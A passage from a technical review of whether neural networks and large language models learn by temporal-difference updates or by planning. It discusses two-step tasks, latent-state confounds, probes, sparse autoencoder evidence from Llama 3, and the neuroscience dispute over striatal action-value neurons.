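
The evidence that training finds the constructed weights is stronger for TD learning than for planning. Wang and colleagues object that the network of Lin and colleagues is overly complicated and that there is no evidence of any training procedure producing it. However, value iteration requires an exact maximum over actions. Lin and colleagues compute it using feed-forward layers with ReLU units, but a linear-attention network cannot, because it only multiplies and adds the contents of its tokens. Finding that such a network runs TD learning after training therefore does not show that training favors TD learning over value iteration.

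The depth bounds do not rule out planning in shallow networks either, because they give the number of layers that is enough for a particular construction, not the number that is necessary. Value iteration extends its reach by one step per round, but a network could instead join one-step connections into two-step ones, then those into four-step ones, and so on, reaching 16 steps in four rounds. A network with too few layers for the construction of Lin and colleagues might still work out long routes this way.

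The constructions suggest where to look in a trained network. In Wang and colleagues' construction, memory tokens carry TD errors and only the query token carries a value, so a search for values in the memory tokens could fail even though the network runs TD learning. In Lin and colleagues' construction, the token for the current state contains estimated transition probabilities and values for every state. A trained network may match one of these layouts, or it may compute good actions in a way no one has yet described.

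## Behavioural experiments and what they cannot separate

A transformer can run either a model-free or a model-based learner, so we cannot infer from the architecture which kind training has produced. The most direct way to find out is to observe how the network behaves. Psychologists cannot read an animal's learning algorithm directly either, and researchers have borrowed their experiments to test networks.

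### Devaluation

The classic test changes what an outcome is worth and checks whether behaviour changes with it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the design in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. Then the animal can press both levers again, but neither delivers any food. An animal that knows which lever leads to which flavour will prefer the lever for the flavour that was not paired with illness. An animal that has only stored a value for each lever will press both as before, because it has never had a bad result from pressing either one.

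Withholding the food is essential, because a model-free learner could learn from the error produced by one bad pellet after a press. The second lever controls for a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both. Animals usually pass the test early in training but can fail it after long practice, which many researchers interpret as a shift from model-based to model-free control.

Passing the test does not prove that an animal or a network plans, since an agent with a successor representation also passes. The test also gives only a few informative choices per animal, because the animal soon learns that the levers no longer deliver food. This is less of a problem with a network, since an experimenter can clear its context and repeat the test as often as needed.

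### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduces a task that changes the value of an outcome in every round. A person first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its usual second-stage state 70 per cent of the time and to the other one 30 per cent of the time, and these probabilities never change. There the person chooses between two more options, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly.

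The most informative rounds are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. A model-free learner strengthens the first choice because a reward followed it. A planner becomes more likely to switch, because the other symbol usually leads to the rewarded state. After a rare transition without a reward, the planner tends to stay and the model-free learner tends to switch.

The standard analysis looks at how often people repeat their first choice in the next round, which is the stay probability. In one common version, researchers fit

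$$\log\frac{P(\text{stay})}{P(\text{switch})}=\beta_0+\beta_R R+\beta_T T+\beta_X X,$$

where $R$ is ½ after a reward and −½ otherwise, and $T$ is ½ after a common transition and −½ after a rare one. The interaction term $X$ is ½ after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, and −½ in the other two cases. A simple model-free learner should have a positive $\beta_R$ and no interaction, while a planner should have a positive $\beta_X$ and no separate effect of reward.

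Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 rounds each and found both effects. The effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 people and the interaction in 10, including 7 who showed both. They then fitted a learner that chooses by a weighted average of the two kinds of value,

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\text{planned}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}(a).$$

The median weight $w$ on the planned value was 0.39, and the mixture described the group better than either kind of learner alone. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free TD errors. So even in people, the task did not reveal two cleanly separate systems.

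### A recurrent network with a planner's pattern

In 2016 Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested a recurrent network on a simplified version of the task. They had trained it, like their bandit networks, with a model-free actor-critic method. Action 1 leads to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and the network makes no further choice. The better state is chosen at random at the start of each ten-round episode, but the transition probabilities are the same in every episode.

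Suppose the network chooses action 2, reaches S2 by a rare transition and receives a reward. A planner with a learning rate of 0.5 that initially values both states at 0.5 raises the value of S2 to 0.75. It now values action 1 at 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.6875 and action 2 at 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5625, so it switches to action 1. A model-free learner with the same learning rate raises the value of action 2 itself from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves action 1 at 0.5, so it repeats action 2.

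A latent-state learner does neither. It assumes that either S2 or S3 is the good state, with equal odds at the start. A reward in S2 is nine times as likely if S2 is the good state as if S3 is, so one reward there raises the probability that S2 is good to 0.9. The learner follows a fixed rule of choosing action 1 if S2 is probably good and action 2 if S3 is. It therefore switches, as the planner does, but without working out the consequences of either action. The table shows the four possible results of choosing action 2.

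| Result of action 2 | Planner (values of actions 1 and 2) | Model-free learner (values of actions 1 and 2) | Latent-state learner (probability that S2 is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to S3, reward | 0.5625, 0.6875: stays | 0.5, 0.75: stays | 0.1: stays |
| Common transition to S3, no reward | 0.4375, 0.3125: switches | 0.5, 0.25: switches | 0.9: switches |
| Rare transition to S2, reward | 0.6875, 0.5625: switches | 0.5, 0.75: stays | 0.9: switches |
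| Rare transition to S2, no reward | 0.3125, 0.4375: stays | 0.5, 0.25: switches | 0.1: stays |

The trained network's stay probabilities matched the planner's pattern. As on the bandits, the network performed at chance when its inputs did not include the reward. The result shows that a model-free outer loop can produce an inner loop that behaves quite differently from a simple model-free learner.

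This result does not show that the network planned, because the latent-state learner makes the same choices. The good state changed from episode to episode but the transitions did not, so the fixed rule "if S2 is good, choose action 1" was correct throughout training. The outer loop could easily find this rule and store it in the weights, leaving the network to learn in context only which of the two states was good. Wang and colleagues wrote that they "suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They expected more varied training tasks to favour more explicit planning, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks that had learned to approximate dynamic programming on random mazes.

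*Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to a network with a long-term memory. At the end of each task, this network saves its internal state with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, the network retrieves the saved state and adds it to its current one through a learned gate.

In their version of the two-step task, the good and bad states had a 10 per cent chance of swapping in every round. In each of the last 50 rounds of a 100-round block, the network saw a cue from an earlier round before making its first choice. If it then reached the same second-stage state as in that earlier round, it always got the same reward. When the cue came from a rewarded round, the best choice was therefore the action that usually led to the state where the reward occurred, even if the network had reached that state through a rare transition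 in the earlier round.

Ritter and colleagues fitted the network's choices with a weighted sum of four strategies. One model-free and one model-based strategy used the previous round, and another model-free and model-based pair used the remembered round. In rounds without a cue, the network's choices showed both strategies based on the previous round. In rounds with a cue, they also showed the model-based strategy based on the remembered round, but not the model-free one. Other researchers had found the same combination in people.

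The four candidates did not include a latent-state strategy. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, a network can store the rule "if the cue recalls a reward in the first state, choose the first action", which produces the same choices as the model-based use of memory. The fit shows that the network's choices depended on where the remembered reward had occurred, but not that the network used a transition model to make them. Ritter and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2016 experiment as showing that the network learned model-based control, without repeating the doubt that the experimenters had expressed.

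### How a model-free learner can pass for a planner

Akam and colleagues had described the latent-state strategy a year before the network experiments, in simulations of the task. They found that planning hardly increases reward in the original version. With settings tuned to maximise reward, a model-free agent received a reward in 55.8% of rounds and a model-based agent in 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only at the second stage. An animal or a network trained on reward would therefore gain little by planning in that version.

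They therefore studied a reduced version in which planning is worthwhile. The common transition has a probability of 0.8, and each second-stage state offers a single action. The reward probabilities are 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, and they swap every 50 rounds. Here the model-free agent achieved 0.594 and the model-based agent 0.649. An agent that always knew the better first action would achieve 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But the changes that made planning worthwhile also made the standard analysis unreliable in two ways.

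One problem is that the model-free agent itself now showed the interaction between reward and transition. It updated the value of its first choice from the final reward alone and made no use of the transition, so the effect could not come from its learning. It came from what the agent already believed before the round began. The probability of each result depends on whether the agent has chosen the better first action:

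| Result of the round | After the better action | After the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones are each four times as likely after the better action as after the worse one, and the ratio is reversed for the other two results. When the agent chooses the better action, that action usually already has a clearly higher stored value. When it chooses the worse one, the two values are usually close, or it has explored at random. The agent therefore stays more often after the same results that make a planner stay.

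Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction from earlier work solves this problem. It adds a term to the regression for whether the previous choice was the better one. With this term, the spurious interaction disappeared for the model-free agent, while the model-based agent's interaction fell to about two thirds of its original size. When the reward probabilities drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much better the choice had been. In the original task the spurious effect was so small that Akam and colleagues saw no reason to doubt the earlier results from people.

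The experiment with the recurrent network could have produced a stronger version of the effect. Its reward probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, which turns the ratios of four to one into nine to one, and Wang and colleagues used the conventional analysis without the correction. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model-free learner of this kind also tends to stay after any reward, whereas they describe the network's pattern as perfectly model-based.

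The other problem is harder to correct, because it concerns learners that really do respond to the combination of reward and transition. Akam and colleagues simulated two of them. One, the reward-as-cue agent, treats the result of the last round as a signal, which can be reward or no reward in state *a* or reward or no reward in state *b*. It learns by an ordinary model-free rule how good each first action is after each of these four results. It comes to choose action A, which usually leads to *a*, after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and action B otherwise. These preferences stay the same when the reward probabilities swap. Between swaps, a pure form of this rule picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, which gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61. In the simulations too, the agent did better than the standard model-free agents.

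The reward-as-cue agent passes the stay-probability test, even with the correction, but an analysis that covers more past rounds distinguishes it from a planner. A planner's choices depend on many past rounds, with recent ones counting most, while this agent uses only the last round.

The latent-state agent does not have this weakness. It keeps a probability $b$ that *a* is the good state, updates it by Bayes' rule to $b'$ after each round, and then allows for a chance $\omega$ that the states have swapped:

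$$b\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,b'+\omega\,(1-b').$$

It usually chooses action A when $b$ is above one half and action B when it is below. Its choices depend on past rounds in much the same way as a planner's, and its success rate did not differ significantly from the model-based agent's. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by comparing how well each model fitted the simulated choices. In each case the model that had generated the data fitted better, but the differences were small, and the comparison used ten sessions of 10,000 rounds each. Human experiments typically have about 200 rounds per person.

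An experimenter can collect any number of rounds from a network, so sample size need not be an obstacle. A more serious problem is that a network's strategy may not exactly match any of the fitted models, and then a slightly better fit for one of them means little. Networks are also more likely than people to use these strategies. Akam and colleagues thought that people in most experiments had too little practice to discover the regularity, and had learned the true structure of the task from the instructions anyway. A network gets no instructions and trains until it has exploited whatever regularities raise its reward.

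Akam and colleagues do not count the latent-state strategy as model-based, because it does not predict the next state from an action. But they call its hidden states a form of world model, and suggest that model-based and model-free learning are better seen as ends of a spectrum. Other researchers have argued that planning could also look model-free in this task, if it is done over whole sequences of actions.

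### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues proposed addressing this by letting the transition probabilities change as well. If action 1 usually leads to S2 in some stretches of trials and to S3 in others, a reward in S2 is no longer enough to determine which action to choose next. Both the reward-as-cue rule and the simple latent-state rule then fail whenever the transitions are reversed, whereas a planner only has to update its transition model.

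Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, put this into practice with 17 mice and more than 230,000 rounds. The mice chose between an upper and a lower port. Each choice led to a left or a right port, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where the mice might get water. Both the reward probabilities and the transition probabilities changed from time to time. The mice adapted to both, and somewhat faster to changes in the transitions. Mice on a version with fixed transitions behaved very differently, which suggests that they used another strategy.

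Reversals also change the pattern a planner should show. Because the planner now has to learn the transitions, each common transition strengthens its estimate that the chosen action leads where it expected, which makes it more likely to repeat that action. In simulations, such a planner showed separate positive effects of reward and of common transitions, and a smaller interaction between them.

The earlier example shows how far this can go. Suppose the planner starts from the true transition probabilities and, after the rare transition from action 2 to S2, moves its estimate for action 2 towards what it has just seen by a fraction $\eta$:

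$$\hat p(S2\mid a_2)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\times 0.25+\eta .$$

If $\eta$ is above two thirds, the estimate exceeds 0.75 and action 2 looks like the better way to S2. The planner then stays after a rewarded rare transition, so this choice can come from either a model-free learner or a planner that has quickly revised its model.

The mice matched neither kind of learner. Rewards and common transitions each made them more likely to repeat a choice, as they would for a planner, but the interaction between reward and transition in the most recent round was close to zero, as it would be for a model-free learner. A simple mixture of the two kinds of learning did not fit well either. The best description combined both kinds of learning with gradual forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices over several rounds, and separate values for choices and for the movements needed to make them.

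Reversals would rule out the simplest shortcuts in a network, but not every shortcut. In the recurrent network's version of the task there would be four hidden situations:

| | S2 is good | S3 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 usually leads to S2 | Choose action 1 | Choose action 2 |
| Action 1 usually leads to S3 | Choose action 2 | Choose action 1 |

Akam and colleagues point out that a fixed rule now needs hidden states that combine where rewards occurred with which actions led where. Such a rule may be hard for a mouse to discover, but a network trained on many episodes with reversals could learn to infer which of the four combinations applies and store an answer for each in its weights. Reversals are strong evidence of planning only if there are too many possible layouts for the weights to store an answer for each, as with the 20 passages.

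Success on the task would also not distinguish a planner from an agent that uses a successor representation. The second-stage states come one step after the choice, so the successor representation, a table of how often each action leads to each state, contains the transition probabilities. Multiplying this table by the state values gives 0.6875 and 0.5625 in the worked example, the same values the planner computes. Distinguishing the two requires changing the layout of longer routes, as with the closed passage in the corridor.

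### Histories on which candidate algorithms disagree

An experimenter can also search for situations in which the candidate algorithms would act differently, rather than for one characteristic pattern. In the recurrent network's task, suppose the network has visited S2 three times and was rewarded on the first two visits but not the third. The planner with a learning rate of 0.5 values S2 at 0.4375 and S3 at 0.5, so it chooses action 2. The latent-state learner has two observations in favour of S2 and one against, all equally strong, so it gives S2 a probability of 0.9 and chooses action 1. Repeating this history many times would show which of the two the network resembles. But a planner with a learning rate of 0.1 would value S2 at about 0.54 and also choose action 1, so the test distinguishes only between fully specified algorithms.

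Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They fix a set of histories $h_i$ with weights $w_i$ before looking at the trained network, and measure the distance between two policies as the average total variation between their action probabilities:

$$d(\pi,\mu)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_i),\,\mu(\cdot\mid h_i)\big).$$

If the network is within $\epsilon$ of one candidate, and all the candidates are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, that candidate is the nearest. For example, if a network is 0.04 from candidate A and candidate B is 0.10 from A, the network must be at least 0.06 from B. If the candidates are only 0.07 apart, the network could be as little as 0.03 from B. When each measured distance can be wrong by up to $\zeta$, the candidates must be more than $2\epsilon+2\zeta$ apart to guarantee that the nearest candidate also has the smallest measured distance.

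Wu and colleagues applied the method to their tool-choice task, in which each tool has a cost. They trained transformers with a policy-gradient method and different rewards. An outcome reward depended only on the final guess and the cost of reaching it. A one-step reward scored each action only by its immediate progress. A third reward also scored each step, but provably kept the same best actions as the outcome reward. For comparison, they trained other networks to imitate Bayesian dynamic programming, which plans over all the remaining tool calls.

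They selected 4,096 histories on which at least two candidates clearly differed. The candidates included full planning, looking one or two calls ahead, choosing the tool that most reduces uncertainty for its cost, and fixing the whole sequence of tools in advance. The table shows the average distances for four candidates, with the smallest in each row in bold.

| Training | Full planning | Two calls ahead | One call ahead | Reducing uncertainty |
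|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | **0.043** | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 |
| One-step reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | **0.047** | 0.138 |
| Step rewards with the same best actions | **0.046** | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 |
| Imitation of full planning | **0.018** | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 |

On 1,024 histories where full planning and looking one call ahead favoured different actions, the networks with the outcome reward chose the full planner's action 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the networks with the one-step reward. The networks with the third reward behaved like those with the outcome reward, so the difference came from which actions the reward favoured, not how often it arrived.

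A further experiment varied how much credit an action received for later progress. The networks agreed with the full planner on 6.9 per cent of these histories with no such credit, 49.0 per cent with a discount of 0.7, and 87.9 per cent with full credit. At discounts of 0.7 and 0.85, the candidate that looks two calls ahead matched the networks most closely over the larger set of histories.

They also increased the number of remaining tool calls from two to four while keeping the evidence and the currently available actions the same. Action probabilities shifted by 0.187 in the networks trained on the outcome reward, close to the full planner's 0.204, but by only 0.021 in the networks trained on the one-step reward. Training on the final outcome therefore made present choices depend on future opportunities, which is what planning should do. But a learned rule that takes the number of remaining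 calls as an input could have the same effect.

The difference between rewards also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Wu and colleagues trained on a text version of the task. With the outcome reward, the model was closer to full planning (a distance of 0.131) than to looking one call ahead (0.191). With the one-step reward, it was closer to looking one call ahead (0.114, against 0.268 for full planning). The nearest candidate for each reward stayed the same when the wording was new, but the fits were much looser than for the small transformers.

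These experiments do not test whether a network is model-free or model-based. All the candidates update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and differ mainly in how they use those beliefs to choose. None is a standard model-free learner, and the prompt again gave the reliability of each tool.

The guarantee also may not apply to the histories that Wu and colleagues used, as they acknowledge. It depends on the average distance between each pair of candidates, whereas they required one large disagreement per history. The imitating networks were 0.018 from full planning and 0.075 from looking two calls ahead, so these two candidates are between 0.057 and 0.093 apart. The networks with the outcome reward were 0.043 from full planning, so the guarantee would cover them only if the candidates were more than 0.086 apart.

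The result also depends on the list of candidates. For the outcome reward, full planning was closer than the runner-up by 0.038. Without the candidate that looks two calls ahead, the margin would have been 0.139. Research on people suggests that the usual lists are incomplete. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for people whose choices in the two-step task were predicted better by a language model than by the standard mixture of planning and model-free learning. They used the language model's internal activity to suggest what the mixture lacked, and added components such as switching between rules and changing the balance between the two strategies over time. On two new sets of human data, the extended mixture fitted better than the original, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted better than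 a mixture extended from the choices alone. The study concerns people's strategies, not the language model's own strategy in the task.

Even the right list would not identify a unique internal algorithm, as Wu and colleagues caution, because for some pairs of algorithms no history could separate them. Suppose a planner infers which state is good exactly as the latent-state learner does, and assigns probability $b$ to S2. In the recurrent network's task, it then values S2 at $0.1+0.8b$ and S3 at $0.9-0.8b$. Weighting these values by the transition probabilities gives

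$$Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)=0.5\,\big[V(S2)-V(S3)\big]=0.4\,(2b-1).$$

This is positive exactly when $b$ is above one half, which is also when the latent-state learner chooses action 1. If both always take their preferred action, they choose the same action after every possible history. They differ only in whether their computation uses the values of S2 and S3 and the transition probabilities, and finding that out requires looking inside the network.

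## Reading values out of a network

Researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs, so they can look for values and temporal-difference (TD) errors. A network that keeps a value for each state and corrects it using TD errors should contain both. Finding them takes several steps, and any step can produce a convincing but false result.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The experimenter first chooses a quantity, such as the value of the current state, and calculates its correct size $v_i$ in many situations. The network then goes through the same situations while the experimenter saves a vector of its activity, $h_i$, from one layer and one token. A linear probe learns to read the quantity out of the activity by minimizing

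$$\sum_i\left(w\cdot h_i+b-v_i\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. A more flexible probe might work out the value itself from other information, such as the positions of the agent and the goal.

A probe's close fit to its training data is weak evidence that the network represents values. The activity vectors of the language model Llama 3 70B have 8,192 entries, so a probe without the penalty can usually match 8,192 arbitrary numbers exactly. The experimenter therefore has to test the probe on tasks that were not used to fit it. New steps from the same tasks are not enough, because the probe may have learned which places in those tasks are near the goal. The experimenter also has to compare the result with, for example, that from an untrained network or from a simpler quantity that could explain it. The last step is to test whether changing the network's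 activity changes its choices. If the network uses the value of going left to choose, adding a positive multiple of $w$ to its activity should make it go left more often, while adding a random vector of the same length should not.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, followed these steps with language models that moved through 5 × 5 grids described in text. The models saw only the four neighbouring cells at each step, but their prompt kept what they had already seen. For each possible move, the researchers trained probes to decode the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal, counting unseen cells as open. They fitted the probes on 1,200 maps and kept 200 others for validation and testing. The probes ranked the moves correctly even where a known obstacle forced a detour, so they were not just decoding the obstacle-free distance to the goal.

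The models often failed to act on this information. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose a worse move in 58.3 per cent of situations even though the probe had identified the best one. For the largest model the figure was 34.2 per cent. The reverse, in which the model chose the best move but the probe failed to identify it, occurred in at most 1.8 per cent of situations. Adding the probe's direction to the network's activity had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A probe can therefore find a value that the network does not use when choosing a move.

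Luo and colleagues compared pairs of observations that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the change in activity from the change in value, $\Delta h\approx B\,\Delta v$. A probe's direction need not capture this relationship, since it only has to predict the value. Adding $B\,\delta v$ to the activity, for a desired change in value $\delta v$, shifted choices more consistently than using the probe's direction, especially in later layers. But blocking a cell also changes the network's information about the map, and $B$ may include that change too, so the effect need not come from the value.

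### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

Experimenters who do not know where in a network to look can use a sparse autoencoder. Large models mix many concepts in the same entries of their activity vectors, so a single entry seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each vector $h$ as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. It computes a strength for each of thousands of features, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(f(h))$, and reconstructs the vector from these strengths as $g(z)$. Training minimizes $\lVert h-g(z)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1^2$, where the second term pushes most strengths to zero. The experimenter can then compare each feature with a quantity of interest, or set its strength to zero and put the reconstruction back into the model. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which autoencoders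 trained on the same data learned different features.

The main evidence for TD learning in a language model comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* by Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024). They had Llama 3 70B play a game described in its prompt, in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing, and the second earned points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It did better than chance and often found the best path, while a smaller version performed roughly at chance.

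The researchers fitted several learners to Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the learner gives higher probabilities to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2,729. A myopic version, which considers only immediate reward, scored 2,864, and a learner that repeats frequent past actions scored 5,745, worse than chance. In the appendix, the researchers report that Q-learning's advantage over the myopic version was statistically significant across runs. Q-learning also fitted better than a look-up model they added there, which favours whatever action was taken in the same state in the best episode so far. But even Q-learning fitted loosely. There were at most 6,000 choices, so it gave the actual choice a typical probability of no more than about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

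Demircan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks, or layers. The feature that best matched the Q-learner's TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Both the feature and the TD error jumped when the rewards or transitions changed mid-run. Switching the feature off made Llama earn less reward and play less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD-like feature by −10 made features in later blocks match Q-values and TD errors less closely.

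These interventions are good evidence that Llama used information in the feature, but weaker evidence that the information was a TD error, because the control feature may have had little to do with the task. An equally active feature would have been a stricter control.

### Would a planner look different?

Neither the main text nor the appendix fits a planner to Llama's choices. The first choice never earns points, so the myopic learner has no preference there. Q-learning's better fit therefore shows that Llama's first choice depended on later rewards, but a planner's would too. The transitions were also deterministic, so the game had none of the rare transitions psychologists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learners.

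Suppose an agent goes left, then right, and earns 9 points for the first time. With the study's discount of 0.99, a planner immediately values going left at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. A basic Q-learner with the study's learning rate of 0.1 raises the value of going right at the apple to 0.9, but its value for going left from the start stays at zero. On the next visit, that value rises to only 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.09. With enough experience, both learners value going left at 8.91 and prefer the same path, so they are easiest to tell apart soon after they first find a reward. If the random policy chose evenly, the first seven episodes included the best of the four paths in about 87 per cent of runs, so a planner could have favoured that path from its first free choice.

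The Q-learner in the study was slightly more complex than this. It averaged TD errors over the last four transitions, and in the other tasks it used the whole history. Reusing past transitions makes it more like a learner that replays its record, and replay can produce the same values as planning with a model estimated from that record.

The TD-like feature does not settle the question either. Anyone can calculate $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ from a planner's values, and the result will also jump after an unexpected reward or an unexpected move to a better state. A planner must detect such surprises to correct its model, so removing a feature that tracks them should harm its choices too. The runs with changed transitions could have helped distinguish a planner from a Q-learner, because the two recover from such changes at different speeds. Demircan and colleagues used these runs to train the autoencoders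 and to compare the feature with the TD error, but not to compare Llama with a planner.

In a second experiment, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents moving through a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next actions. It predicted better when the records contained the true rewards than when they contained random ones. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features had little effect. But because Llama was predicting Q-learners, it could have been representing their values without learning by TD errors itself.

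A feature that seems to encode value in this grid could also encode distance to the goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and each step before that lost 1, so the best total from $d$ steps away is $2-d$ before discounting. Once an agent has learned the grid, a feature for closeness to the goal will therefore match its values well. The appendix extends the task to a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, where the look-up model stayed near chance and Llama did not. This rules out simple copying of the best episode, but not planning or a representation of distance.

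The third experiment had no rewards or actions. Llama read a random walk over 15 words, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the highest possible accuracy was 25 per cent, and Llama reached 24.3. Its features correlated more strongly with the successor representation, the table of expected future visits (maximum 0.62), than with a table of one-step transitions (0.49). They also correlated more strongly with the TD errors for learning the successor representation (maximum 0.60) than with a measure of surprise based on the transition table (0.18). Switching off the feature that best matched the TD errors reduced Llama's accuracy to 18.9 per cent.

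This is the study's only comparison with a model-based alternative, and that alternative stops at one step. A network that has learned the transition table $T$ can compute the successor representation from it:

$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}.$$

Finding $M$ therefore does not show that the network learned it by TD errors. The match with TD errors is also less independent than it looks. Once $M$ is accurate, the error after a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

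$$\gamma\Big[M(s',:)-\sum_{s''}T(s,s'')M(s'',:)\Big],$$

which compares the row for the new state with the average row for the states that could have come next. Features that contain the new state's row will tend to correlate with this error, whether or not the network uses it to learn.

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both played the two-step game worse than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately. Yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's. The signals are therefore not unique to Llama, and a model that has them won't necessarily choose like a Q-learner.

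### Later searches in language models

Later studies have found value-like signals in other settings. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, defined value as the chance that a model will solve its current problem. They could predict success from less than 1 per cent of the entries in an activity vector. In one model, setting these entries to zero in a single early layer reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, but changed recall of facts by less than four percentage points. Setting the same number of random entries to zero had almost no effect on mathematics accuracy.

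They also found entries that tracked changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of a solution to the next, and called these "dopamine neurons". They calculated the changes by having the model complete each partial solution many times. This signal resembles a TD error, but the experiments don't show that it corrects a stored value, as a TD error does in TD learning. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, partly because the selected entries may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. In one small model, question length predicted success slightly better than the value entries did.

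Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied something closer to learning from rewards in context. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant had to discover a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from feedback of +1 or −1. Within an answer written after the assistant had discovered the rule, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activity before the words that satisfied the rule from its average activity after them. The resulting direction separated the two stages well for 25 rules not used to construct it. Moving the activity along this direction towards high value made the model less likely to reconsider its solutions to mathematics problems, and moving it towards low value made the model more likely to do so.

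This direction seems to reflect the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than the value of each available action. When Jiang and colleagues raised an option's value in the user's message, the model did not choose it more often. Another language model wrote the conversations, so the experiment also does not show how Qwen3-8B would learn from its own trials. These later studies make it more plausible that language models represent expected success, but the main evidence that they learn from rewards by TD errors still comes from Demircan and colleagues' experiments.

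### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have long disputed similar evidence. Many studies reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose activity followed the value of one action. Researchers typically fitted Q-learning to an animal's choices, calculated the values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of two actions in every trial, and looked for neurons whose firing was significantly related to exactly one of these values. Between 10 and 40 per cent of neurons passed this test, depending on the threshold.

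Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The test classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons. It did the same for 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, although the action values came from an unrelated simulation.

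This happened because values change gradually as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing can drift just as gradually. Two slowly changing quantities often correlate by chance. The usual significance test assumes that trials are independent, so it greatly overstates the significance of the correlation. Longer recordings do not help, because with more trials the test accepts weaker correlations as significant and still does not correct for the drift.

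Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A neuron passes only if the match with its own session is unusually strong. In simulations, drifting neurons passed only about as often as expected by chance, while 29 per cent of the neurons that did follow a value still passed. In recordings from rats, applying the test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32 to 3.6 per cent.

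A second problem remains even without drift. The researchers simulated a learner that stores no values, only a tendency $W$ to choose action 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-W}},\qquad W\leftarrow W+\alpha(2R-1)(a-p).$$

Here $R$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. This learning rule is a form of REINFORCE. The researchers nevertheless fitted Q-learning to the learner's choices and calculated values that it had never used. The standard test then classified neurons that encoded only $p$ as action-value neurons in 38 per cent of cases. The choice probability $p$ rises with $Q_1$ and falls with $Q_2$, so such a neuron is related to both. But in noisy data often only one relationship is significant, and the test treats the other as absent.

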